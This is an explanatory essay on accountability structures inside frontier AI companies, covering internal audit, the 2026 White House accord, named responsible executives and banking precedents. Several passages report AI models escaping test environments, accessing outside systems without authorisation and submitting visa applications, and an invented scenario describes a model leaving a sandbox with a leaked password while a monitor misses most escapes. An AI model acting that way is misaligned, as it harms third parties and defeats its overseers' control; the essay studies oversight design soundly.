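# Binding and visible accountability structures inside AI companies

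## What it means for an AI company to be accountable

An accountability structure is a standing arrangement that obliges someone in a company to explain safety decisions to a body that can judge them and impose consequences. In companies that develop advanced AI, it can be a senior executive who answers personally for safety, a committee of directors, an internal audit unit, an outside auditor, or a protected channel for staff to raise concerns. Most of the debate is about frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Their safety decisions are about what to build, how thoroughly to test it and when to let people use it.

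A company's board of directors oversees the business and can appoint or dismiss the chief executive. A public benefit corporation, the legal form that both Anthropic and OpenAI have adopted, is a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. A safety framework is a developer's written policy on which risks it tests for, what safeguards they trigger and who decides. These frameworks began as voluntary documents, and lawmakers then borrowed from them. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research institute GovAI, lists California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act among the laws that build on them. By May 2026, OpenAI (2026) had in turn published a second document that recast parts of its framework to fit the Californian and European requirements.

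People use the word "accountable" loosely, often as a compliment. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, a 2007 article on European government, Bovens complained that the concept had come to resemble a dustbin of good intentions, and proposed a narrower definition. Accountability, in this definition, is a relation between an actor and a forum. The actor is obliged to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The actor can be a person or an organisation, and the forum can be a boss, a court, a parliament, an audit office or a journalist.

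Suppose a developer's head of safety must tell a board committee about a test in which a new model gave real help with a biological weapon. The committee can demand the raw results, ask why the launch date has not moved, and stop the launch. This is accountability in Bovens's sense. If the head of safety could choose which results to bring, the committee would hear mostly good news. If the committee could not ask questions, it would only hear a presentation. If it could ask questions but could not delay the launch or affect anyone's job, the company could ship the model on schedule despite the committee's objections. In all three cases there would still be a report, and outsiders might see little difference.

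Scholars disagree over whether accountability requires consequences or whether explanation and debate are enough. Bovens sides with those who require at least the possibility of a sanction, because that possibility separates answering to someone from merely informing them. The sanction need not be a fine, and the forum need not impose it. A national audit office usually cannot force a ministry to do anything, but it can expose waste to a parliament that can. An auditor with no power over an AI company could play the same role if a board or regulator were prepared to act on its findings. Transparency differs from accountability because, on its own, it gives a forum information without obliging anyone in particular to examine it, ask questions or act.

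### The problem of many hands

Bovens's definition assumes that the forum can identify the actor, which is hard in a large organisation. The political theorist Dennis Thompson named this difficulty "the problem of many hands" in his 1980 article *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*. He argued that so many officials contribute to a decision, in so many ways, that it is hard to hold any one of them morally responsible. The problem gets worse over time, and Bovens describes the result as an interplay of "fatherless traditions and orphaned decisions". Committee members inherit rules they did not write, add a few of their own, and leave before anyone learns whether those rules worked.

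People in organisations commonly excuse their actions by saying that someone else would have done the same thing if they hadn't. This is often true, because many of them are replaceable. Thompson (2017), in *Designing Responsibility*, explains that a forum should still reject the excuse because it shifts responsibility to the next person in line, who can offer the same excuse, and so on until nobody is responsible.

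Punishing only individuals penalises people whose own mistakes seem tiny beside an oil spill or a banking crisis, while punishing only the organisation treats its careless and careful members alike. Thompson proposes that the organisation designate specific people in advance to oversee its structure, with a duty to spot defects in how it works and to fix them or recommend a fix. If a known defect then causes a disaster, everyone knows whose job it was to address it. The overseers need both independence and inside knowledge, which are hard to combine because much of the best information comes from friends in the organisation. Thompson also concedes that it is ironic to solve a problem of too many hands by adding more, though with more exact duties.

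### From training to launch

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out the steps to release, which readers can follow to look for points where responsibility could be lost. The details may have changed since then. In August 2026, Constantin reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that a revision was under way.

Researchers choose the data, method and amount of computing power for training a model, but the model develops abilities that no single person put there, and some may be dangerous. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022) points out that it is hard to isolate which part of a machine-learning pipeline contributed to a later harm.

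Next, every model that the framework covers goes through automated evaluations, and staff compile the results into a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI leaders. The panel can decide whether the model has crossed a capability threshold or ask for deeper work, such as attacks on the model by human experts or studies in a biology laboratory. The panel weighs all the evidence, so test scores alone don't settle its conclusion. The testers can therefore deflect blame later by saying they only took measurements, and the panel can do so by saying it relied on them. Outsiders may not even know who the testers were. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, relayed a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July. OpenAI disputes this and says the team still exists.

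If the model has crossed a threshold, the company needs safeguards: refusals that users cannot easily bypass, monitoring of use, limits on who gets access, and tighter security. A Safeguards Report sets out how severe harm could still occur, how well each protection works and how much risk remains. OpenAI expects most launches to reuse protections from earlier ones. This saves a great deal of work, but a safeguard can stay in use after the people who vouched for it have left and the assumptions they made about a weaker model no longer hold.

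Then the Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation. It can only support deployment, request more evidence, or find the safeguards inadequate and propose alternatives. OpenAI's leadership appoints the chair and appoints members to one-year terms. Leadership can also decide without the group's participation, and the framework rules out any ability to "filibuster". If something goes wrong, members can truthfully say that the group only advised.

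The decision to launch belongs to the chief executive or a designee, who also accepts any remaining risk. A committee of the board oversees these decisions. Formally, accountability is clearest at this step because one person says yes or no. In practice, that person relies on summaries and can shift responsibility to the experts who recommended the launch or the directors who raised no objection.

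After launch, customers build the model into their own products, adjust it and use it in ways that no test anticipated. But exposure to risk can begin before launch. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, treats internal deployment as a separate stage between research and external deployment, because a capable model used inside the company can already do damage. A forum that reviews only public launches will miss the risks of internal deployment.

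Even so, a test result under this procedure can change what a company has to do. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that the model Astra had met the framework's Critical threshold for cybersecurity, the first OpenAI model to do so, and that it required stronger safeguards. But a company can have good decision rules without making anyone clearly responsible for each risk. G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, has a governance board of four senior officers and a rule that development must pause if security falls short of the required level. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scores it at 75% for its go/no-go protocols and at 0% for having a clearly defined owner for each key risk.

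### Why start with the company

Individual engineers, the model itself or the state could also be held accountable. Engineers know the system best, but each controls one piece of it, rarely sees the whole and is replaceable, and the harm that worries people is out of all proportion to any one engineer's contribution. The model is a stranger candidate. It can produce explanations on request, but it has no job, savings or licence to lose, and the people who can change its behaviour work for the developer. The state can serve as a forum, potentially the strongest one, but it does not run the tests or release the system, and it knows only what the company tells it or what the law lets it demand.

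An AI company has the information about its models, sets its employees' incentives through pay, promotions and deadlines, and decides whether to release the models. *Ensure Accountability Across the AI Lifecycle and Value Chain* (2024), published by the US telecommunications agency NTIA after a public consultation, similarly found good reasons to hold developers accountable, because they make critical early decisions and have privileged knowledge of their systems. It also found good reasons to include the businesses that deploy the models, since the harm depends partly on how a model is used and no developer can identify every risk beforehand. The deployer may well be the better one to hold accountable for a hiring tool that treats applicants unfairly. But the argument for starting with the developer is much stronger when a model can find and exploit unknown security flaws, or causes trouble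 before any customer has used it.

Accountability starts with the company, but someone inside it must also be responsible. A fine on a company still affects the people in it, and individual officials still have to carry out the reforms. Thompson objects to holding *only* the organisation responsible.

The main doubt about internal accountability is that a company under pressure from rivals may be unable to restrain itself, however well its oversight is designed. Anthropic's first safety framework promised to pause development and deployment if adequate safeguards were not ready in time. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explains the retreat from that approach as a response to a collective action problem: if one developer pauses while others press on, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the world may end up less safe. Anthropic acknowledges that this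 situation has not yet arisen. It now publishes recommendations for the whole industry but says "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It does promise to delay if it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon match it. OpenAI has reserved the right to adjust its safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous system without comparable ones, provided that it admits the change publicly, does not meaningfully raise the overall risk and stays more protective than the rival.

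"If we don't build it, someone else will" is essentially the excuse that Thompson rejected from officials. It fails for companies for the same reason, because every developer can use it and then no one is responsible. The prediction may still be right, so a company could be to blame for racing even if pausing alone would not make anyone safer.

The doubt undermines accountability less than it undermines restraint. Even a company that cannot realistically stop can be required to justify continuing to people who have the power to refuse. Anthropic has a rule roughly like this. Ordinarily, the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer approve the company's risk reports and then inform the board. When the case for going ahead relies heavily on what competitors are doing, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must explicitly approve the report.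 The rule therefore adds scrutiny when the competitive argument is most tempting, though it is unclear whether the directors would ever refuse.

### Binding and visible

A rule is binding if someone other than the company can enforce it, so that the company cannot drop or ignore it at will. A structure is visible if outsiders can see and check its design, how it works and its results. Visible structures are not necessarily binding, though it is easy to assume they are because companies tend to announce their promises in public and an announcement feels like a commitment.

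Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap is visible but not binding. The company publishes its goals for security and other safety work, with some redactions, keeps the old versions online and promises to grade its own progress publicly. Anthropic says the goals are "not hard commitments", and it can change them. Missing a goal may embarrass the company, which Bovens counts as an informal consequence, but no outsider can make Anthropic meet the goal. The accord that six AI companies signed at the White House in September 2026 has the same weakness. *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* (Austin, 2026) describes it as voluntary and notes that it has been called "morally binding".

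Bank supervision is the reverse case, binding but largely hidden from the public. A US bank examiner can require a bank to fix a weak control, and the bank may face formal penalties if it doesn't. But federal rules keep the examination report confidential and prohibit the bank from publishing it, so depositors may never learn of the demand.

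## How the layers of control and checking fit together

Many banks use the three lines model to settle who checks whom inside the company, a question they faced long before AI developers did. The model divides the work among the people who run a risky activity, the specialists who oversee the risk, and the auditors who check both. The Institute of Internal Auditors, the profession's international body, set it out in a 2013 position paper as the "three lines of defense", then revised it in 2020 and renamed it the "Three Lines Model".

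### The three lines model

The first line is the people who make and deliver the product. In an AI company, they are the researchers who train a model, the engineers who test it and build its safeguards, and the product managers who want to launch it. They are responsible for the risks they create, and they report through their managers to the chief executive.

The second line consists of specialists in risk, compliance and security who advise the product teams, monitor them and challenge their decisions. These specialists are still part of management and usually answer to the chief executive too, although a company can give its head of risk direct access to the board.

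Internal audit, the third line, checks everyone else's work and answers to the board. The board sits above all three lines, and external auditors stand outside them. The Institute treats the lines as roles rather than departments, and all three operate at once. A small company can give one team both first-line and second-line work, but internal audit has to stay independent of management.

Suppose the head of research sets the pay of the person who audits the research team's safety tests. Without being ordered to cover anything up, the auditor learns which findings are unwelcome, and a "serious weakness" becomes an "opportunity for improvement" by the second draft. The head of research can also cut the auditor's budget, steer the audit towards something harmless, or delay the report until after a launch. Directors who receive the report have no way of knowing what earlier drafts said.

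The Institute therefore wants internal auditors to answer to the board, to have unrestricted access to people and data, and to plan their work without interference. It adds that independent auditors should still talk to engineers, since auditors who never do will misread what they find. This is a bigger problem for AI developers than for most companies, because many of the people who can tell a good test of a dangerous capability from a poor one work on the team that built the test.

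In *Three Lines of Defense Against Risks from AI* (2023), AI governance researcher Jonas Schuett explained how AI companies could adopt the model. He expected it to expose risks that nobody covers, make existing risk work more effective, and help the board oversee management. The first benefit would help with the problem of many hands, because a company that has to assign every risk to someone will notice the ones it cannot assign. The article is a proposal, and Schuett did not test the model in an AI company.

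The model had critics in banking well before then. In *The "Four Lines of Defence Model" for Financial Institutions* (2015), Isabella Arndorfer and Andrea Minto found that the people taking risks often had the wrong incentives, that second-line staff lacked independence or skill, and that internal auditors' own risk assessments could be subjective. They proposed counting external auditors and bank supervisors as a fourth line and having them share more information with internal audit. Extra lines don't help much, though, if the people in each one assume that someone else has caught the problem.

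### Evidence from banks

Researchers have been able to study whether any of this reduces losses in banks. In *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (2013), Andrew Ellul and Vijay Yerramilli scored the risk function at just over seventy large US bank holding companies, the parent companies that own banks. Their index included whether the company had a chief risk officer, whether that officer was among its five best-paid executives, how the officer's pay compared with the chief executive's, and how active and experienced the board's risk committee was. Relative pay is a crude measure, but it is hard to fake and gives some indication of whose view prevails in a disagreement.

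Companies that scored higher before the financial crisis had lower tail risk, fewer bad loans, and better profits and share returns during it. Ellul and Yerramilli measured tail risk by the average fall in a company's shares on its worst 5% of trading days. Over the whole period from 1995 to 2010, a higher score in one year went with lower tail risk and a higher return on assets in the next.

Banks may hire powerful risk officers because they are already cautious, in which case the officers may deserve little of the credit for lower risk. Ellul and Yerramilli compared each company with itself over time, which removes the effect of any difference between banks that stays constant. But this comparison can't separate the risk officer's effect from that of a new chief executive who arrives, promotes the officer and cuts risky lending in the same year.

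Vincent Aebi, Gabriele Sabato and Markus Schmid looked more closely at reporting lines in *Risk Management, Corporate Governance, and Bank Performance in the Financial Crisis* (2012). They found that banks whose chief risk officer reported directly to the board had better share returns and returns on equity in the crisis than banks whose officer reported to the chief executive. Standard measures of good governance, such as board independence, mostly showed no benefit, and some were associated with worse results.

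The banking findings are correlations, and they come from an industry with decades of recorded losses and daily share prices. AI developers have a short history of incidents, and nobody can yet compare their risk functions with outcomes. Still, the banking evidence is a reason to care about the second line and its access to the board, as well as audits.

### The White House accord

The most prominent attempt to apply layered checking to frontier developers is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September 2026. It is named after President Trump's preferred term for AI and is two pages long, including a page of signatures (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Trump signed it, as did the chief executives Dario Amodei (Anthropic), Jensen Huang (Nvidia), Sundar Pichai (Google) and Mark Zuckerberg (Meta), OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman,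 and xAI's founder, Elon Musk. xAI was by then part of SpaceX (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*), so reports from September tend to list xAI and reports from December list SpaceX.

The companies played a large part in designing the checks on them. Stan (2026), in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*, relays reports that Zuckerberg pitched the idea of an accord at a state dinner for China's president, Xi Jinping, and then drafted its text. Gold (2026), in *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge*, cites a source who said Zuckerberg began thinking about it at that dinner, the week before the signing. Microsoft and Amazon attended the White House meeting but did not sign.

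Each company promised four layers of "controls and audits". Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* reproduces much of the wording:

- **Internal controls** monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and deployment. They cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and they must ensure that models do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".
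- **An internal team** ensures that the controls, monitoring and detection are "operating as intended", and that the company fixes any problems.
- **An independent external auditor or evaluator** assesses whether the same controls, monitoring and detection work.
- **An independent committee of the board** hears from the people who run the controls and from both sets of auditors, internal and external, and ensures that problems get fixed.

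The September text had no dates. The companies agreed on some at a meeting on 3 December with the Super Intelligence Force, the administration's AI task force, chaired by director of national intelligence Jay Clayton. Stan (2026) lists them in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire its external auditor and announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls in place. The board committee's target is less firm. The companies "will aim" to have it meet by 31 January to review compliance, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

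These dates allow a company to hire its auditor a month before it has any minimum standards for the auditor to check against. That is workable if the auditor spends January learning how the company operates. But the committee's first meeting could fall on the day the standards are due, before there are any audit results, so the directors would have to rely largely on management's word when reviewing compliance.

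The wording also changed. In September, the internal team and the external auditor were meant to check whether the *controls* worked. In the December statement, companies form a team and hire an auditor "to monitor model safety", which sounds more like running the controls than checking them. This may just be loose drafting, but a company that took it literally could relabel its existing safety testers as the internal team and leave nobody checking their work.

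### Where the accord and the three lines model differ

| Layer in the accord | Closest role in the three lines model | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | First line | The accord does not say which managers own the controls |
| Internal team | Internal audit, mixed with second-line work | The team also has to see that problems get fixed |
| External auditor or evaluator | External assurance, outside the three lines | The accord makes it a layer in its own right |
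| Independent board committee | The board, above the three lines | The accord gives the task to a dedicated committee |

The internal team fits awkwardly into these layers. The accord refers to "internal" auditors who report to the board committee, which suggests that the drafters had internal audit in mind. Yet they did not call the internal team "independent", as they did the external auditor and the committee. They also made the team responsible for getting problems fixed. Internal auditors normally follow up on repairs without taking charge of them, because an auditor who managed a repair would later have to judge their own work.

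A company could resolve this by building the team as a second line, close to the engineers and with the authority to press for repairs, but it would then have no internal audit. If it builds the team as a true internal audit unit, nothing else in the accord requires a risk function that can challenge the product teams before they decide, which is the function best supported by the evidence from banking. The sensible answer is to have both, which the accord allows but does not require.

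### One finding on its way to the board

An invented but plausible case shows how the layers would work together. Mascellino counts four incidents, reported by Anthropic, in which its Claude models reached the internet from test environments and accessed other organisations' systems without authorisation. Meta and OpenAI have also disclosed incidents in which models reached beyond their test environments.

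Suppose that, three weeks before launching a model, a developer tests it on a hacking exercise inside a copy of a corporate network. The copy is supposed to be isolated from the internet, but someone has misconfigured it. The model gets online, finds a password that a programmer left in public code, and uses it to log in to an unrelated firm's server.

An automated monitor flags the connection, and an engineer on the testing team reads the log the next morning. The engineer stops the run, saves the records and tells the team's manager. The manager has to bring in security and legal staff, who need to warn the owner of the server. So far the controls have worked reasonably well.

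Next, someone has to classify the problem. If they call it a configuration error, the team can close the gap and rerun the test that afternoon. If they also treat it as evidence about the model, which carried on after leaving the exercise, the team needs new tests and the launch may slip. Both descriptions are accurate, but the people choosing between them would have to explain the delay, so "configuration error" is much more convenient. A second-line risk function could make the decision instead. The accord allows the testing team to keep it, and the team can then close the ticket without the finding going any further.

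The internal team learns of the incident if the testers record it in a register or if the team searches the logs itself. It has to find out whether the control worked, not whether the gap is now closed. It reviews earlier tests and finds that the gap had been open for five weeks. The model had used the gap three times, and the monitor had caught only one of those uses.

The company now has a second problem, a monitor that misses most escapes, and the testers had no particular reason to look for it. The internal team must press for a repair and then make sure someone tries to break out again. It may fail if it needs the head of research's permission to see the logs, or if it accepts the testers' word that they have fixed everything.

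The external auditor may never hear of any of this, because the contract might cover only models already on sale, or the sample of incidents the auditor sees might leave this one out. An auditor with broad access would test the monitor independently and report that it is unreliable, but would have no power to repair it or hold back the model. And if the auditor starts in January and reports in June, customers will already have been using the model for months.

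The board committee is the one body that should hear from everybody, which is the best feature of the accord's design. The testing team's report mentions one configuration error, since corrected. The internal team's report describes three escapes and two missed alerts. Directors who compare the two will see immediately that something is wrong. If the chief executive's office merges them into one summary, the directors may see one line about a "containment event, resolved". The committee must ensure that the company fixes the problem, but it might not meet until after the launch, and the accord does not specify whether it can delay a launch.

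The server's owner learns of the intrusion if the company's lawyers report it to them. The government might learn of it separately. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reported that the task force told AI companies in October to report incidents. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) traced the task force's first action to an Anthropic model that submitted visa applications during testing, according to a State Department spokesman. The accord itself does not require the company to tell the public.

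Most of the points where this finding could stall are easy to fix. Someone outside the testing team can rate how serious an incident is, and someone other than the person who made a repair can test it. A company can also report every escape to the chair of the board committee the same day, however the testers label it. The signatories can choose whether to adopt such rules.

### What the accord leaves out

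The accord sets no penalty for a company that ignores it and names nobody to enforce it. Missing the December deadlines carries no penalty either (Faisal, 2026, *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*). The companies have a deadline for hiring auditors but none for completing the audits. The signatories promised that the four layers would give the public "confidence that the technology is operating as intended" (Webindia123, 2026, *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence*), but they did not commit to publishing what the auditors find.

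At the signing, Trump said he would name someone to oversee the agreement, and The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reported that he was considering a 10-person board to police the safety of AI tools. The task force has since acted as a kind of supervisor by calling the companies in and getting them to agree on dates. The dates have some force because a company will be embarrassed to miss one it has given the White House, but the task force has far less power than a bank examiner.

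Reactions split over how far to trust the companies. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, told Rugaber and colleagues that he was sceptical of putting "so much faith in self-policing", and pointed to the recent hacking incidents. Alex Pascal of the Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society argued that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers would reduce the harm. Shri Narayanan, an engineer at the same university as Jia, was more favourable because he thought the accord balanced regulation with room for innovation, including innovation in making models safer. The companies already took some of the promised steps in some form, or had promised them before, so it is hard to say how much the accord added.

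The case for the accord is that it is a start. Six competitors have accepted the same basic design and agreed to meet regularly to update their standards, and they acknowledge in the text that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws". A shared template makes legislation easier to write, and it weakens any later complaint from the signatories that external audits are unworkable.

Lawmakers who took up the offer would still have to settle most of the difficult questions, starting with what makes an auditor independent and what an audit must cover. Without such rules, a company can satisfy the accord by hiring the least demanding auditor it can find. In *I audit tech companies for a living* (Federal News Network, 2026), a technology auditor asked for rules on the profession for this reason, arguing that a credible audit market would also keep careless auditors from undercutting careful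 ones.

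## Naming the executive who answers for a safety decision

A named responsible executive is a senior person who is personally accountable for a defined safety duty. The White House accord does not require one, and a company could put all four of the accord's layers in place without any manager knowing that they were responsible for a particular risk.

A case involving monitoring during training shows why naming the responsible executive matters. In 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, during a test. Constantin reports that OpenAI was not running its new monitoring on that model because, according to chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, the company had underestimated what the model could do. That explanation does not identify who was responsible for checking the model's capabilities.

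To make one person answerable, a company would define the duty precisely enough that someone could break it, for instance that no training run above a set level of capability starts without monitoring. It would assign the duty to a person rather than a team, since team members can blame one another. That person needs the authority to stop a run and the budget to monitor it, which can be large. The monitoring OpenAI now requires on its most capable training runs adds about 20% to the computing power they use. The company also needs to record what the executive knew and decided at the time. The executive needs to have something to lose, such as a bonus, the job, or permission to hold a similar job elsewhere.

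An executive who answers for a safety decision without having authority over it is a scapegoat. A head of safety who has to ask the head of research for computing power, and who can only advise on the launch date, will still be the obvious person to dismiss after an accident. The people who refused the computing power keep their jobs, and the next head of safety has the same limited authority.

Naming an executive does not make them accountable if they face no consequences for a careless decision. They can sign whatever they are given just before a launch, because they won't be penalized for a careless approval, while a refusal would annoy their colleagues. In one respect this is worse than naming no one, because it may give outsiders false reassurance.

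### Who decides at the leading developers

At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations and the chief executive or a delegate decides. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, described the same arrangement in November, with Sam Altman as chief executive. OpenAI also makes the chief executive or delegate responsible for providing the framework's resources, including those for extra work on safeguards. This is a good combination because whoever accepts the remaining risk can also commit resources to reducing it.

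The record-keeping requirements are weaker. OpenAI promises to document the reports that reach the advisory group, along with the group's decision and reasoning, and employees can ask for a summary. For major launches, it also promises to publish its reasons for deploying. But the framework does not identify the delegate or require the chief executive to write down their reasons for rejecting the group's advice, which an investigator would want most.

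OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* for Californian and European law. The section on allocating responsibility for risk makes two companies responsible for compliance, OpenAI OpCo LLC in the United States and OpenAI Ireland Limited in the EU, and gives the Irish company's board oversight for EU purposes. It names no individual and refers readers to the older framework for more detail.

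The dispute over OpenAI's preparedness team shows how hard it can be for outsiders to identify who is responsible. The team assessed whether models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. The Financial Times reported that the team was broken up in July and that senior staff in existing teams took over its work, with separate owners for biological and cyber risk. OpenAI disputes this account. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) includes a statement from a spokesperson, who said that research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement all report to Saachi Jain, the head of safety.

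The two accounts agree that the work is split by subject and differ mainly over whether this still counts as a team. Dylan Scandinaro, who had run preparedness since February, now studies the implications of AI that improves itself. Stan (2026) reported in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* that the previous head of safety, Johannes Heidecke, left in July as the company merged safety and research under a new vice president. Jain therefore seems to have taken over, together with subject leads whom OpenAI did not name. OpenAI had not identified Jain as the executive in charge of this work until it disputed a news story.

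There is a reasonable case for the split. As The Next Web notes, a central risk team can end up filing warnings that nobody acts on, and specialists who sit with the engineers may catch more. But under the split, nobody below Jain sees the whole picture. Jain's formal authority is also limited. The Preparedness Framework gives the head of the safety organisation a part in overseeing the process, but no power to hold back a launch.

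Anthropic comes closest to having a named responsible executive. Its Responsible Scaling Officer is a designated member of staff who is responsible for carrying out the company's safety framework. GovAI traces the commitment to create the post to the first version of the policy, in 2023, and it survives in version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July 2026. Anthropic gives the officer these duties:

- proposing changes to the policy
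- approving development and deployment decisions on the basis of the risk assessments
- reviewing major contracts for consistency with the policy
- overseeing how the company carries the policy out, including whether the work has enough resources
- receiving and dealing with reports of possible breaches
- deciding how to interpret the policy where it is unclear

The officer and the chief executive make the final decision on risk reports together, and the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust receive the internal feedback along with each report. This gives the officer real power and leaves a decent record, but the policy doesn't say what happens if the officer and the chief executive disagree. In practice, the chief executive is likely to prevail. The policy also sets no personal penalty for an officer who does the job badly, although a complaint about the officer's conduct must reach at least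 one director.

Anthropic has admitted to breaking its own rules. In an online review of its first year under the policy (Anthropic, 2026), it reported finishing one round of evaluations three days late and leaving some basic techniques out of others. It judged the risk minimal, and the new policy lengthened the interval between evaluations from three months to six. The slip was small and the candour is welcome, but Anthropic didn't say in the review who was responsible for the deadline.

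Stokel-Walker found Anthropic's share prospectus less clear than its safety policy about who has the final say on releasing a dangerous model. Kevin Frazier, a law professor at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit mandate to defer to the board. The safety policy does specify who decides in ordinary cases, though the company can amend it.

Other developers have published less about which individuals are responsible. The 2025 versions of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework left an appropriate governance body to judge whether a model is safe enough, and the February version gave the company's AGI Safety Council as one example. Meta's 2025 Frontier AI Framework left approval to "a leadership team". xAI's 2025 Risk Management Framework came closer by providing for "risk owners" who would answer for reducing particular risks, but it did not name them.

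*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored twelve developers before Anthropic rewrote its framework in 2026. The median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was 0%. Anthropic scored 75%, and G42, Cohere and Microsoft scored 25% each for mentioning a similar role without describing it in detail. The scores are based on documents, so a company with a powerful risk officer would still score badly if its documents didn't mention the role.

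### What the EU code asks for

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, calls for a much fuller allocation of responsibility. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta declined to sign. Commitment 8 of that chapter covers responsibility for "systemic risk", the code's term for large-scale harm from the most capable models.

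The code divides responsibility into four duties. A committee of the board or another suitable independent body oversees how the company manages risk. The executives who run the activities that create the risk, such as the head of research or the head of product, own it. They have to manage the risk and the response to serious incidents, and they delegate parts of this work to the managers of particular products or research areas.

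At least one other top executive, such as a chief risk officer, is responsible for supporting and monitoring that work, which includes carrying out risk assessments. This person must not also run research or product development. Someone like the head of internal audit provides assurance, an independent view of whether the whole process is adequate. That person reports to the overseeing body and draws on outside reviewers where appropriate.

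A large company that allocates the duties this way can presume that it has met this part of the commitment. It can choose another arrangement, but then it has to show that the alternative also meets this part.

Commitment 8 also requires management to ensure that these people get enough staff, money, information and computing power. The company must promote a healthy risk culture, in which leaders explain the safety framework to staff, employees can challenge decisions, and incentives discourage excessive risk-taking.

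The code's provisions on authority and budget are better than anything in the White House accord. Its separation between owning a risk and monitoring it is also demanding. In October 2024, Anthropic made Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer, its Responsible Scaling Officer. A scientist of that rank can understand the tests and stand up to colleagues, but an officer who also leads research could not be the independent monitor the code describes. Anthropic could give the monitoring duty to someone else.

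The code's main weakness is that it binds companies but sets no penalty for an executive who neglects a duty. It also doesn't require companies to publish the names of the responsible executives, so OpenAI may have told EU officials more about its executives than it has told the public.

### Bankers who have to show reasonable steps

After the financial crisis, a British parliamentary commission concluded in 2013 that senior bankers had escaped accountability by "claiming ignorance or hiding behind collective decision-making". Britain responded with the Senior Managers Regime, which began in 2016 and later spread to most of the financial industry.

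Regulators must approve a senior manager before that person starts the job. The firm submits a statement of responsibilities, which sets out what the manager answers for, and banks must also keep a map showing how all the statements fit together. Firms must assign every responsibility on a set list to somebody, so they cannot leave an awkward one unassigned.

If the firm breaks a regulatory requirement, the regulator can act against the manager responsible for that part of the business. The regulator must show that the manager did not take the steps a person in that position could reasonably have taken to prevent the breach. Parliament originally planned to make managers prove that they had taken those steps, but dropped the idea before it took effect. Managers are judged on their conduct, so a manager who asked the right questions, delegated to competent people and followed up has a defence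 even when the result is terrible.

The regime already covers AI. *AI Governance Is Becoming a Named Accountability* (Noon, 2026) explains that regulators considered creating a separate responsibility for AI, received feedback opposing it, and confirmed that whoever runs a business area answers for the AI used in it. The manager in charge of retail lending is therefore accountable for the AI that helps decide who gets a loan. This avoids making a separate "head of AI" take the blame for systems that other people run. The arrangement suits a bank that buys or builds AI for a known purpose better than a frontier developer, where the model itself is the hazard and every department is involved with it.

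The case of TSB, a British bank, shows how the test works. In 2018, the bank moved its customers to a new computer system, and many lost access to their accounts. Regulators fined the bank £48.65 million. In 2023, the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises the country's banks, also fined the former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620. It found that he had not taken reasonable steps to ensure that TSB properly supervised its main technology supplier, including getting enough assurance that the supplier was ready. An AI executive who launches a system because a testing team says everything is fine would be in a similar position.

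Such cases are rare. The best-known earlier one was a 2018 fine of £642,430 on Jes Staley, then chief executive of Barclays, for trying to identify a whistleblower. The low count is hard to interpret, because managers may be behaving better for fear of a penalty, or they may have noticed that penalties are rare.

In the Prudential Regulation Authority's 2020 evaluation of its Senior Managers and Certification Regime, about 95% of the firms surveyed said the regime was having a positive effect on how individuals behaved. I give that figure less weight because the firms were answering their own regulator.

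### Chief executives who sign the accounts

The United States adopted a narrower requirement after accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires the chief executive and finance chief of a listed company to sign a certification with every annual and quarterly report. They certify that they have read the report, that to their knowledge it contains no material falsehood, and that they are responsible for the company's controls and have evaluated them. They also certify that they have told the auditors and the board's audit committee about serious weaknesses in those controls and any fraud involving management.

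An executive who knowingly signs a false certification under the Act's criminal provision faces up to ten years in prison, or up to twenty if they do so wilfully. The word "knowingly" matters. Richard Scrushy, head of the hospital company HealthSouth, was the first chief executive to face trial under this provision. Five of the company's former finance chiefs had pleaded guilty to taking part in its fraud, but Scrushy denied knowing about it, and a jury acquitted him in 2005.

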